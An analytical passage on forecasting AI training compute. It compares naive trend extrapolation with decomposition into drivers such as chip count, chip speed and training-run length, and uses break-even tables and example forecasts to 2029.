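If d is larger than s × r, the decomposition never breaks even. The table gives the break-even length for a trend that grows 4.2x a year and has one driver that stops after a year. An error of 0.1 in log terms is about 10% a year.

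| Share of growth from the driver that stops | Parts off by 0.1 a year | Parts off by 0.2 a year | Parts off by 0.4 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | Never |
| 40% | 1.2 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 80% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.5 years |

These figures assume that no other driver takes over. If another driver does fully take over, the decomposed forecast will be too low by as much as the naive one would otherwise have been too high. If the chance of this is q, the average advantage of decomposition falls from s × r to s × r × (1 − 2q). With a 40% share and an error of 0.2, a 25% chance of replacement raises the break-even length from 1.5 years to 3.3. If the chance is 50%, the naive forecast always does at least as well.

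How soon decomposition improves a forecast can depend on how well the drivers are measured. Training time, for example, has grown 1.4x a year and may reach its limit in about six months. Epoch AI's separate trends for number of chips, chip speed and training time multiplied to 3.6x growth in training compute a year instead of the measured 4.2x, an error of 0.15 a year in natural log units. With that error, decomposition becomes more accurate than extrapolating total compute after 11 months if nothing replaces longer runs as a source of growth, and after six years if there is a one-in-four chance that something does. Using only models with complete data reduced the error to about 0.02, and decomposition then becomes more accurate after about seven months in both cases.

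The rule would have failed in 2018. Carey's budget limits were about four years away, so the rule would have favored the 3.4-month doubling trend for at least that long, even though the trend had already ended. S therefore has to be the earliest date at which any limit might apply, including technical ones. OpenAI's analysis mentioned limits on how many chips could usefully work on one model, which deserved as much attention as the budget limits.

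For forecasts of less than a year, a naive extrapolation from recent data is usually better unless a specific limit is very close. For forecasts of one to three years, decomposition is worth the work if a driver behind much of the growth has a known limit and the drivers together reproduce the measured trend. Longer forecasts need decomposition because they extend past several limits, but they also need wide ranges. In the biological anchors model, the combined rate was off by about 1.1 a year in log terms, which is more than most individual drivers contribute.

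### Reporting both forecasts

The two forecasts should have the same starting value, dates and definition of the outcome, so that any difference comes from the drivers. For example, both could forecast the compute of the largest training run as a multiple of its November 2026 level. The naive forecast extends growth of 4.2x a year. The decomposed forecast assumes that training time stops growing in May 2027, which reduces growth to 3x a year from then on.

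| Date | Naive forecast | Decomposed forecast | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2027 | 4.2x | 3.5x | 1.2 |
| November 2028 | 18x | 11x | 1.7 |
| November 2029 | 74x | 32x | 2.3 |

OpenAI aimed for its 2018 compute estimates to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3, and outsiders' estimates for today's closed models are probably no better. Data on total compute may therefore not be enough to distinguish these forecasts until the second half of 2029. The length of training runs could distinguish them much sooner, and a report should state in advance which observations would do so. If the longest runs are still getting longer at 1.4x a year in 2028, the decomposed forecast was wrong about the limit on run length. If they have leveled off but compute still grows 4.2x a year, another driver is growing faster to make up the difference.

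A report that combines several forecasts should explain how much weight each one gets. Lifland and colleagues run their three methods separately before combining them. They give the most weight to coding uplift, partly because they find it easier to say what level of uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder, though they acknowledge that the time horizon is easier to measure. Readers who care more about measurement can then change the weights.
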